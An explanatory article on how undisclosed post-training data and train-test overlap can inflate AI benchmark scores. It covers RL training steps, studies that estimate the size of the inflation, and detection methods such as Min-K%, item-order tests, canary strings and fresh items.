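# Undisclosed post-training data and the reliability of AI benchmark scores

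## What is post-training data, and why can outsiders not check it against the tests?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare language models, and they usually release a new model with a table of scores in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. Readers take a high score as evidence that the model can handle similar problems in general. That inference is safe only if the training data did not include the test items or close variants of them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "train-test overlap" for the extent to which the training data includes such items. Overlap becomes contamination when it makes a score a misleading measure of ability on unseen tasks.

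Outsiders cannot measure how much the training data of most leading models overlaps with the tests, because the companies keep that data private. Post-training is the last part of training, in which a model learns to answer, reason and act. The problem is worst there because post-training data looks much more like a test than ordinary text does.

### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the models of the same name.

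In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, this was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar sources. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, which blurs its boundary with post-training.

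Post-training proper begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate full responses to prompts. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million prompt-response pairs, and other AI models wrote most of the reasoning in the responses. The team then used 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, to train the model to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning (RL) came last, with about 105,000 prompts. Each RL prompt comes with a way to score whatever the model produces, rather than a response to imitate. The program or model that does the scoring is called the grader.

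### One reinforcement-learning step

*DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open RL system for mathematics. In one such step, the system draws 512 prompts from the training set, and the model writes 16 separate attempts at each, 8,192 in all. The grader compares each attempt's final answer with a stored reference answer and gives 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

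The system then compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. To limit the change in one round, it gives no further gain for raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its earlier value or lowering it below 0.8 times that value.

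If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so the system discards it and draws another. The model therefore learns only from prompts it solves some of the time. Developers also train on the same prompts repeatedly. Ettinger and colleagues extended one RL run from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same dataset, and a test item hidden in such a dataset would have given the model practice on every pass.

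Benchmark overlap works differently in reinforcement learning (RL) than in supervised fine-tuning. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), fine-tuning trains the model on the benchmark question together with a stronger model's response, while RL trains it on the question and on rewards for its own responses. In RL, no written solution enters the training text, but the reference answer still affects the weights. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the RL stage a major potential source of contamination that earlier research had largely overlooked.

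### A training prompt beside a test item

Several copies of the DAPO training set are on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Each record in Hugging Face's *DAPO-17.4k* contains the prompt, a label for its source, the reference answer with its grading rule, and the original question with an index number. A coding record in Olmo 3 pairs a problem with test cases, which are short checks that the grader runs on the model's program. The mathematics entries below are real, but the coding prompt is an invented example in the Olmo 3 format. The coding test item comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises.

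| | RL prompt | Matching test item |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Find the smallest prime *p* such that 2018! is divisible by *p*³ but not by *p*⁴. Reference answer: 509. | Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop; the problem gives her total time at two walking speeds. Reference answer: 204. |
| Coding | Write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. Test case: [3, 9, 4] must give 4. | Write a function that flattens a nested list. Test cases of the form: [1, [2, 3]] must give [1, 2, 3]. |

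The Aya problem was the first question on the first 2024 exam of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers have adopted as a benchmark. One copy on Hugging Face is marked as a test item and includes a link to its origin. Another copy there has neither, and its source label is "math_dapo", the same label that appears in the Hugging Face copy of the training prompts. The label probably just specifies which grader the software should use. Still, anyone who merged this second copy with the training prompts would have little left to distinguish the test problems from the training data.

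### How a benchmark score comes about

A tester puts each item into a prompt, collects the model's response, extracts the final answer and passes it to a grader. The score is the average over all items. The testing toolkit EvalScope accepts only integers from 0 to 999 as AIME answers. Ettinger and colleagues had their models attempt each AIME problem 32 times, with some randomness in the sampling, removed the reasoning before grading, and averaged the results. The 2024 benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

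Agent tasks also need an environment and a harness. The environment consists of the task's files, tools, rules and grader. The harness is software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Lambert argues in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that a score reflects this entire system. In his most extreme example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game-like environment without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one.

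### Kinds of overlap, from closest to loosest

The closest overlap between training data and a test is an exact duplicate, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines as a training example that contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting. In a process called decontamination, developers search the training data for test items and remove the matches. Ettinger and colleagues searched for eight-token sequences from test items and generally removed a training example if it matched at least half of the sequences in an item.

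A reworded item can pass that search. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. They call training on such examples soft contamination. For the list-flattening exercise in the table, they found a function in Olmo 3's midtraining data that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. The DAPO math prompts also include the same problem twice in slightly different words, a sum over triples of whole numbers with the answer 37. A search for identical text would not match the two.

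An even looser form of overlap is a new item from the same source or template. *Re²* (2026) reports a set-up typical of reasoning research. The training problems are the DAPO set, which comes from competitions and the problem-solving site AoPS, and the tests include AIME and the related AMC contest. The test problems may all be new, but they share a style and a stock of tricks with the training problems. Olmo 3 also has template overlap. Its RL data include 15,000 prompts from the training portion of OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark on which the team also reports scores, and instruction-following prompts with constraints sampled from IFEval, another benchmark in its results table.

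Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to show. Zhang and colleagues prefer the neutral word "overlap", partly because they do not think it is always bad. Lambert notes that the official training portions of two older mathematics benchmarks were good data, and that even a lab with no interest in those benchmarks had every reason to use them. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that developers may now want to train on all common tasks, so that performance on unfamiliar ones matters less. They accept this goal as legitimate but ask developers to state that they are departing from the usual assumption that the test lies outside the training data. That seems right, because a score on practised task types is useful to a customer with tasks of those types, but much less useful to someone estimating how a model will cope with a new type.

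In the loosest kind of overlap, the training and test tasks differ but share an environment. Lambert describes a public hub, run by the company Prime Intellect, with more than 2,500 environments used for both training and testing, including AIME and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. A model trained in such an environment has practised with its tools, file layout and grader, even if it has never worked on the test tasks.

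A developer can also tune a model toward a benchmark without training on any test items, by choosing data, settings or model versions that raise its score. Ettinger and colleagues openly did some of this when they tried several learning rates and picked candidate versions by their results on the evaluation suite. According to Lambert, labs "hillclimb" on about 50 benchmarks, which means that they make changes and keep whatever raises the scores. Part of the gain can be luck. In the Olmo 3 tests, repeated runs of the science benchmark GPQA on the same model varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A developer who ran it once on each of five equally good versions and published the best result would gain about 1.7 points on average from chance alone, which no search of the training data would reveal.

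### How test items get into the data

The most obvious way for test items to enter training data is through public repositories. Benchmark creators post their items on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and developers collect text from the same sites. Zhang and colleagues add that many benchmarks reuse material that was already public. The reading test SQuAD, for instance, draws on Wikipedia, so a developer can train on the underlying passages without using the benchmark's own files.

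Developers also reuse datasets that others have assembled. The RL data for Olmo 3's reasoning models combine 13 named sets, including DAPO, each with its own sources. Lambert reports that an earlier project at the same institute found test items in several popular open sets, including UltraFeedback and Evol-CodeAlpaca. Olmo 3's preference data used prompts from both sets, after another round of decontamination. A company that buys tasks from a vendor also risks getting test items, and it may know less about where the vendor's writers found their ideas.

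Test items can also enter training data less visibly, through synthetic data written by other models. The DAPO team had a language model alter problems so that the answers became whole numbers. Ettinger and colleagues had models rewrite many of their coding problems and generate solutions and test cases. If the original problem was a test item, the new version is a reworded test item, which a string search may miss. A model that learned a benchmark in its own training could also reproduce parts of it when asked for new exercises. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and samples from other models as material that can remain after a developer deletes the exact questions.

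Anyone who evaluates a model through a company's online interface sends the test items to that company's servers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the company may store the items and train later models on them. Even a benchmark never posted online can enter training data this way.

### Why outsiders cannot run the check

Measuring overlap requires both the test and the training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, before developers trained models on web-scale text, the designer of an evaluation generally supplied both and could make sure that they did not overlap. Now the developer chooses the training data and often withholds them, while somebody else writes the test and often publishes it. The developer can compare a public benchmark with the training data, but outsiders such as the benchmark's author, rival labs and university groups have only the test.

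Checking post-training data against the tests would take little computing. According to figures from Spiesberger and colleagues, the post-training data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning model come to about 4.4 gigabytes, against 6 terabytes for the pretraining mix. They converted 260 gigabytes of text into a form that allows comparison by meaning in about two days on eight processors. At that rate, the post-training data would take under an hour. They could do this because the institute had published the data. Public weights are not enough for such a check. The same researchers used Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights can be downloaded, but could not inspect the data used to train them. Tuning is just as hard to check because, Lambert writes, no lab discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it used to guide development.

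Most people who rely on benchmark scores cannot see the post-training data. Developers also use the scores, to choose data, settings and which version to release, but they can inspect their own data. Spiesberger and colleagues list researchers, policymakers and the public as readers of benchmark results, and deployment, regulation and research among the decisions that follow. Customers may be the least likely to be misled, because they can try models on their own work. When Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, Lambert found the differences in their headline scores tiny and learned more from using them. A policymaker who takes rising scores as evidence of growing ability often has little to go on besides the published numbers.

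## How much can seeing the test items raise a score?

The increase depends on what share of the test items the model saw in training and how much that raised its accuracy on them. If it saw a share *c* and its accuracy on those items rose from *a* to *b*, its overall score rises by *c*(*b* − *a*).

Suppose a model would score 70% on a 500-item benchmark if its training data contained none of the items. If the data contained 50 of them (10%), and accuracy on those 50 rose from 70% to 95%, the overall score would rise by 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points, and the developer would publish 72.5%.

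This leak could add at most 3 points, even if the model got all 50 items right. A model that already solves 95% of the items would gain at most half a point from the same leak, while one that solves 20% could gain up to 8. Leaks can therefore distort scores most on hard benchmarks.

### Noise in the score

A reader could not detect a gain of 2.5 points from a single score. The 500 items are a sample of the questions the benchmark's creators could have asked, and another 500 would give a slightly different result. For accuracy *p* on *n* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2 points here.

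Scores also vary between runs on the same items. Of the standard deviations Lambert lists for the Olmo 3 tests, the largest was about 1.5 points, on GPQA, while the mathematics benchmark MATH had 0.25. A gain of 2.5 points is ten times the standard deviation on MATH but less than twice the standard deviation on GPQA.

Repeating runs averages out run-to-run variation, and adding items reduces sampling error. Neither removes the effect of contamination, which shifts the score in the same direction every time. When two models answer the same 500 items, much of the sampling error cancels because a hard set of questions is hard for both, but the effect of a leak that helped only one model remains. Lambert advises readers to treat a gap of about 1 point between two press releases as noise. By that rule, readers would mistake a 2.5-point gain from a leak for a real difference between the models.

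Test conditions can also change a score by several points. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran published models under standardized settings and got AIME 2024 scores that differed from the reported ones by 7.87 points for one model and 6.14 for another. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 8 points, and even a large leak can be hard to distinguish from chance.

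### Test items in pretraining

When test items leak into pretraining data, the model usually trains on a great deal of clean text afterwards. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether the leak still has an effect after that. They took four small open models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and continued their pretraining on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They ran two versions for each model, one with no test items and one with five copies of the test items from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens. They then gave each model either supervised fine-tuning or RL on the benchmarks' official training portions, which do not include the test items.

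The contaminated models' scores jumped just after exposure, then fell back to about the clean models' level. The gap reopened after either post-training method, with the contaminated models scoring more than 2 points higher on both benchmarks, with one exception, and 4 points higher at most. A developer who checked only the pretrained model would have concluded that the leak had no effect.

These gaps are close to the smallest the tests can detect. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the paper's formula gives a 95% margin of error of 3 to 4 points for the difference between two models at most accuracy levels. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably makes the margin too wide, but it also ignores chance differences between training runs. The consistency of the gaps across models is stronger evidence than any single gap.

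After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After RL, they also had a smaller advantage on GSM-Plus and on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that RL turned part of the benefit of the leak into a more general skill. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSM-Plus result, which is weak because GSM-Plus consists of edited versions of GSM8K problems that the contaminated models had already seen.

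In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems and solutions. They kept the total training text fixed at 20 tokens per parameter. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

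The models were reciting solutions, since their accuracy fell back to practically zero at every reported level of contamination when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. Recitation is also less reliable when the model must write out a whole solution. A model that gives each correct next token a 99% chance will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this pattern when they increased the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, heavily contaminated models recited well. At temperature 1, the score of models trained on 1,000 copies of the test dropped by a factor of about 40. A model that remembers only a short final answer, such as the number that solves an AIME problem, would avoid this difficulty.

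The two studies agree that a handful of copies in pretraining has little visible effect on the pretrained model's score, but their fine-tuning results seem to conflict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training portion made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot what they had memorized. With fewer than 10 copies, however, fine-tuning made the predictions better, and Kocyigit and Yildirim used five. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one, which it can still outscore after forgetting some solutions.

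A third study, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), reports that even a single exposure to the test items can add as much as 3 points when training text grows in proportion to model size. Schaeffer and colleagues note that its benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the model only had to prefer the right option, not write a solution. That probably explains much of the difference from the other two studies.

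### Fine-tuning on test items and reworded versions

Test items in post-training data come near the end of training, so little clean text follows to dilute their effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports an experiment on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on reasoning data, both with and without added test material, which consisted of half the questions from six benchmarks and a stronger model's responses to them. Adding this material raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2% for the Qwen model and from 33.3% to 40.7% for the Llama model. If accuracy on the unseen half of the questions did not change, the Qwen model's accuracy on the seen half rose by nearly 18 points. In four models that had already learned to reason, similar fine-tuning added between 2.7 and 11.8 points.

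Training on some of a benchmark's items can greatly change a model's score on the items it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half: MuSR, which consists of long murder mysteries generated from a logical skeleton; ZebraLogic, which consists of logic-grid puzzles; and MBPP, which consists of Python programming tasks. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on one half and tested it on the original items from both. The training data contained either exact copies or reworded versions of the items, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. A reworded MuSR item was a new story built on the same skeleton, and a reworded MBPP item was a different Python solution to the same task. As controls, they used a related test for each benchmark, with TrueDetective for MuSR, the science test ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

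| Benchmark | Training items | Accuracy before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Reworded | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
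| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

When training on some test items also changes accuracy on the unseen ones, the formula needs a second term. If accuracy on the unseen items moves from *a*′ to *b*′, the total gain is *c*(*b* − *a*) + (1 − *c*)(*b*′ − *a*′). For exact copies of MuSR items, the first term gives 11 points and the second nearly 11 more. On MBPP, exact copies mainly raised accuracy on the copied items, while reworded versions raised it about equally on the seen and unseen halves.

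Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow when it reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related tests. The gains on MuSR and ZebraLogic fit that description, since their control scores hardly moved. But the evidence that these gains are so narrow is limited. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, so it might have improved at detective stories without its score there rising. The control for ZebraLogic uses science questions, which have little in common with logic grids. MBPP has the control most similar to its benchmark, HumanEval, and training on reworded MBPP items raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. Another problem with the ZebraLogic results is that Olmo 3's own RL data already included about half of that benchmark.

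It is also unclear how much of the MuSR gain came from duplication. Training on a particular mystery helped the model solve it barely more than training on other mysteries of the same kind did, as would be expected if the model had mostly learned from Claude's reasoning how MuSR problems work. Training on new MuSR problems that duplicate no test item might have raised the score as much. The researchers also fine-tuned on the items in Olmo 3's data that were closest in meaning to MuSR, and accuracy hardly changed, but they had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in that data. Their control therefore rules out an effect from loosely similar text, but not from practice on the same type of problem. If such practice explains the gain, a developer could remove every duplicate from the training data and keep the advantage.

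A second experiment included reworded test items at a lower rate. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from their search of Olmo 3's data that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are reworded versions of any given MBPP item. They applied that rate to MuSR by including four reworded versions of each of 125 items in a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the set, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models fine-tuned without these items. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model fine-tuned without them got worse between the fifth and tenth pass. Although the rate per item is realistic for MBPP, the 500 additions made up 5% of the set, which gave the models a lot of practice on one kind of puzzle.

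These results seem to contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models gained nothing on reworded problems. The results probably differ because the models started with different abilities. The models in the MATH experiment could solve almost none of the problems without memorization, so they could rely only on the memorized text. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the MuSR items, and it also received worked reasoning that it could reuse.

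### Reinforcement learning on the test items

Much less evidence exists on RL with the test items themselves. A model learns only from RL prompts that it solves some of the time, so the effect should depend on how often it already succeeds. A group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, and a 97% chance if it solves it 20% of the time. One pass would therefore teach the model nothing about most of the problems it nearly always fails, whereas fine-tuning could show it a solution to each. The length of the run also matters, because over ten passes the 15% chance of at least one success rises to about 80%.

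*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* provides the most direct comparison. The researchers ran a short round of RL on the cleanly fine-tuned models, with or without half the test questions. The Qwen model averaged 39.7% with them and 40.5% without, while the Llama model averaged 37.6% with them and 35.4% without. The researchers saw no significant difference. This is weak evidence that RL on test items is harmless, because the run was short and included only two fairly small models.

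Longer runs on test questions can produce large gains. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models by RL on a benchmark's questions without giving them the answers. The model attempted each question 64 times, and its most common answer served as the reference answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after 80 passes through the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 4.6% to 10.0%. Zuo and colleagues report that their method comes close to RL with the true answers, which they treat as its upper limit.

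These figures compare each model with the same model before this training, so they include gains that RL on other mathematics problems would also have produced. Those gains may be a large share of the total, because training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, and the trained models did about as well as models trained with RL on large sets of other problems. The Qwen figures need extra caution because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that even random rewards raise the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not that of a Llama model.

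The gains also depend on what the model can already do, because a majority vote is of little use when most of the votes are wrong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) applied the same technique for 30 steps. One model gained 21.3 points on MATH-500 and another gained 8.7, but neither gained more than 0.3 points on the logic benchmark SynLogic, where both still scored below 2%.

Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test items in the RL data for the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the RL stage, and the researchers think the leak probably caused the increase. The 4.5-point rise is well above the benchmark's run-to-run noise of 0.56. But the score had already risen by 10.4 points during the previous stage, and the researchers found no copies in that stage's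 data. Without a second RL run that leaves out the copied items, nobody can tell how much of the later rise came from the leak.

### From small models to the largest

The controlled comparisons between contaminated and clean training all used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and they found mixed effects of model size. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that the gain from a leak grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of training text. When both increased together, the gain showed no clear trend. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models benefit more from the same number of copies, but that fresh data removes this advantage more readily in larger models. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, the gap between scores on leaked and related tests widened with model size after fine-tuning and narrowed with size after RL.

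The copy counts certainly do not carry over to very large models. For the largest model in the MATH experiment, 100 copies were about 2% of all training text. Spiesberger and colleagues cite 30 trillion tokens for some runs of Meta's Llama 4, and 2% of that would be more than 400,000 copies of the MATH test set. Large models memorize from fewer repetitions, so their threshold is surely lower than 2%, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn against extrapolating their own thresholds. A few stray copies in the pretraining of a very large model probably add little to its score, although later training could restore some of the effect.

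Post-training offers less protection, because its datasets stay small even for large models. A benchmark of 500 items would make up roughly 0.5% of an RL set as large as the one for Olmo 3's reasoning models. Larger models also solve more problems at least some of the time, so RL has more correct attempts to reinforce. But a model that already solves most of a benchmark has little to gain from seeing it. The largest distortions are therefore likely on benchmarks that a strong model solves sometimes but not reliably. The published experiments have not measured the size of these distortions.

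## Can outsiders detect the overlap from the model alone?

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can still try to infer from the model's behaviour whether that data included a given text. Researchers call this membership inference. A detector gives each text a score, and it works if texts in the training data tend to score higher than texts outside it.

### How well a detector separates seen from unseen

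Researchers test a detector on a model whose training data they know. They usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The curve plots the share of seen items the detector catches against the share of unseen items it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold changes.

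A detector with an AUC of 0.7 is poor at identifying which items a model saw in training. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to flag only 5% of unseen items. The detector then flags about 18% of the seen ones. On a 500-item benchmark with 50 seen items, it would flag about 9 of the 50 and 22 or 23 of the other 450, so most of its flags would be wrong.

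Weak evidence about single items can still add up to strong evidence about a whole benchmark. If the model saw all 100 items of a test, and an outsider has 100 unseen items of exactly the same kind, an AUC of 0.7 means that the average scores of the two groups differ by about five standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. This comparison is hard to make in practice because outsiders rarely have items that match a published benchmark and that the model cannot have seen.

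### Text the model finds unusually probable

Most detectors rely on the fact that training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it. The tester feeds in the text, reads off the probability the model gave to each token, and averages the logarithms. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. One variant, Min-K%, therefore uses only the least probable tokens, usually the bottom fifth, on the theory that only unseen text contains a few surprising tokens. In a ten-token question, if the model gives the two least probable tokens probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score (their average log probability) is about −3.5. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4. Other variants compare the text's probability with that of reworded versions, with the text's compressed size, or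 with the probability that a second, reference model gives it.

These methods have done well in small experiments. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tested twelve detectors, some of which score the model's own output, under conditions closer to real post-training. It took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples, preference training on 260,000 pairs and RL on 170,000 prompts. For each stage, it compared 250 random held-out examples in each of four subjects with 250 that the model had trained on. The best detector, a refinement of Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.529. Simple classifiers that used only the wording of the examples, without access to the model, did about as well. The highest single result was 0.618, for general questions after fine-tuning.

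The amount of training data explains much of the gap between this result and earlier ones. When Zhang, Liu and Wei trained the same base model on only 10,000 examples, Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for 100,000 examples. With a reference model for comparison, the AUC fell less, from about 0.83 to about 0.73. Realistic post-training uses each example only once or a few times, so a benchmark that was included many times would probably be easier to detect than these figures suggest.

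The same study shows that a detector can appear to work when it is only picking up a difference in subject. The researchers compared general questions with coding problems, none of which the model had trained on, and got an AUC of up to 0.908. Any experiment that takes its seen items from one source and its unseen items from another can produce the same error. Setting the threshold is also harder in practice than in a study. On coding examples from the 10,000-example model, six detectors averaged 72% accuracy when the researchers could set the threshold using matched examples they knew to be seen or unseen, and between 60% and 64% when they had no such examples.

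### The order of the items

A benchmark usually comes as a file with its items in a fixed order. If that order carries no information, a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than any other order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) built a statistical test on this idea in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

The tester joins the items into one long text in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The tester then shuffles the items, measures again, and repeats this *m* times. If *k* of the shuffled versions turn out more probable than the published one, the p-value is

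*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

The *p*-value is the chance that the published order would rank at least this high if the model had never seen the file. With 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01 if the published order ranks above all of them and 0.05 if it ranks below four of them.

Very small p-values would need an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a version that needs less computation. The tester splits the file into blocks of neighbouring items, for example 50 of them. For each block, the tester takes the log-probability in the published order and subtracts the average over shuffled orders of the same block. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether the mean of the 50 differences is significantly above zero. If the differences average 2 with a standard deviation of 5, the test statistic is 2 / (5/√50), or about 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.003.

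To test this, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in which they had inserted ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test sets that appeared ten or more times all gave p-values below one in ten billion. The three that appeared once gave no significant result. In a further run with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four.

This test has a known false-alarm rate and needs no comparison set of unseen items. That rate holds only if the items' published order is arbitrary, and Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject files in the knowledge test MMLU do not meet this condition. The rate also applies to each test separately, so an auditor who checks 40 pairs of model and benchmark at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms.

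The item-order test is nearly useless for post-training data. It works only if the model was trained on the items in the order of the benchmark file. In the RL step described earlier, the model answers each prompt separately, and a fine-tuning set normally presents each question and its response as a separate example, in shuffled order. A model could therefore be trained on every item in a benchmark without seeing them in that order. The test misses shuffled or reworded copies in pretraining data for the same reason.

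### Recitation and canary strings

A more direct method is to give the model the name of the benchmark and the opening of an item, then check whether it continues the item word for word. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training, since it would have little chance of guessing the names, numbers and phrasing of an unseen problem.

A model's failure to recite benchmark questions is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that a developer can fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data. Post-training also does little to make a model memorize the questions. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model only on the response and treats the question as context, as Zhang, Liu and Wei note, and RL doesn't train the model to reproduce the question either. If a model does recite a question, the question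 was more likely in its pretraining data than in its post-training data.

An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* fits this explanation. They fine-tuned a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, then gave it the first 80% of each question and asked it to complete the rest. They had to supply that much because with less text the model began to solve the problem instead of continuing it. The completions separated seen from unseen questions with an AUC of only 0.53.

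Some benchmark creators prepare for this kind of check by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, introduced the idea. A developer can search for the string and remove any file that contains it, and an outsider can ask a model to produce it. A model that had never seen the string would be very unlikely to produce it by chance.

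According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, creators use canary strings inconsistently, copies of a benchmark often circulate without them, and anyone can remove them. Many test items also come from older sources that never had one. A web page can also cause a false alarm by quoting the string without the test. In post-training, whoever turns a benchmark file into separate prompts and reference answers will usually drop the string, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

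### Fresh and altered items

A tester can check whether the model does worse on items it cannot have seen, instead of testing what it remembers. This requires only the model's answers, so it works on any model that people can use. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI reported strong results for the model on problems from the programming site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outside user then found that it solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones he tried.

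Most gaps are much smaller than that, and chance can hide them. For two sets of 500 items and a model that solves about 70%, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so a tester could distinguish a gap from chance only if it were nearly 6 points, and would miss the 2.5-point leak from the previous section. With two AIME exams of 30 problems each, the gap would have to reach about 23 points. A gap may also appear because the newer items are harder. A tester can check for that by seeing whether a model that finished training before either set came out shows the same drop.

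Altered items avoid part of this problem, because each new item is paired with an old one. The tester rewords a problem or changes its numbers, then compares the model's results on the two versions. This catches pure recitation very well. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, contaminated models' scores fell to almost zero when only the numbers changed. But changing a number can make a problem harder or easier, so this comparison also needs a clean model as a control.

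Neither comparison detects a model that has practised a benchmark's type of problem. For example, when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR mysteries, its score rose about as much on the other half. Testing it on new mysteries from the same template would therefore have shown almost no gap.

Fresh items can also no longer be assumed unseen as soon as developers train new models on more recent data. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, add new items regularly. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that this costs money and makes scores from different years hard to compare.

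### Why reinforcement learning leaves a weaker trace

Fine-tuning on a prompt *q* with a response *r* minimizes −Σ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁), where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. Every pass makes those tokens more probable, and most detectors test for this higher probability.

RL on a benchmark item reinforces the model's own successful attempts, rather than making a fixed text more probable. Outsiders do not have those attempts. They can test the model on the question, which RL does not train it to predict, and perhaps on a published solution, which may not have been in its training data.

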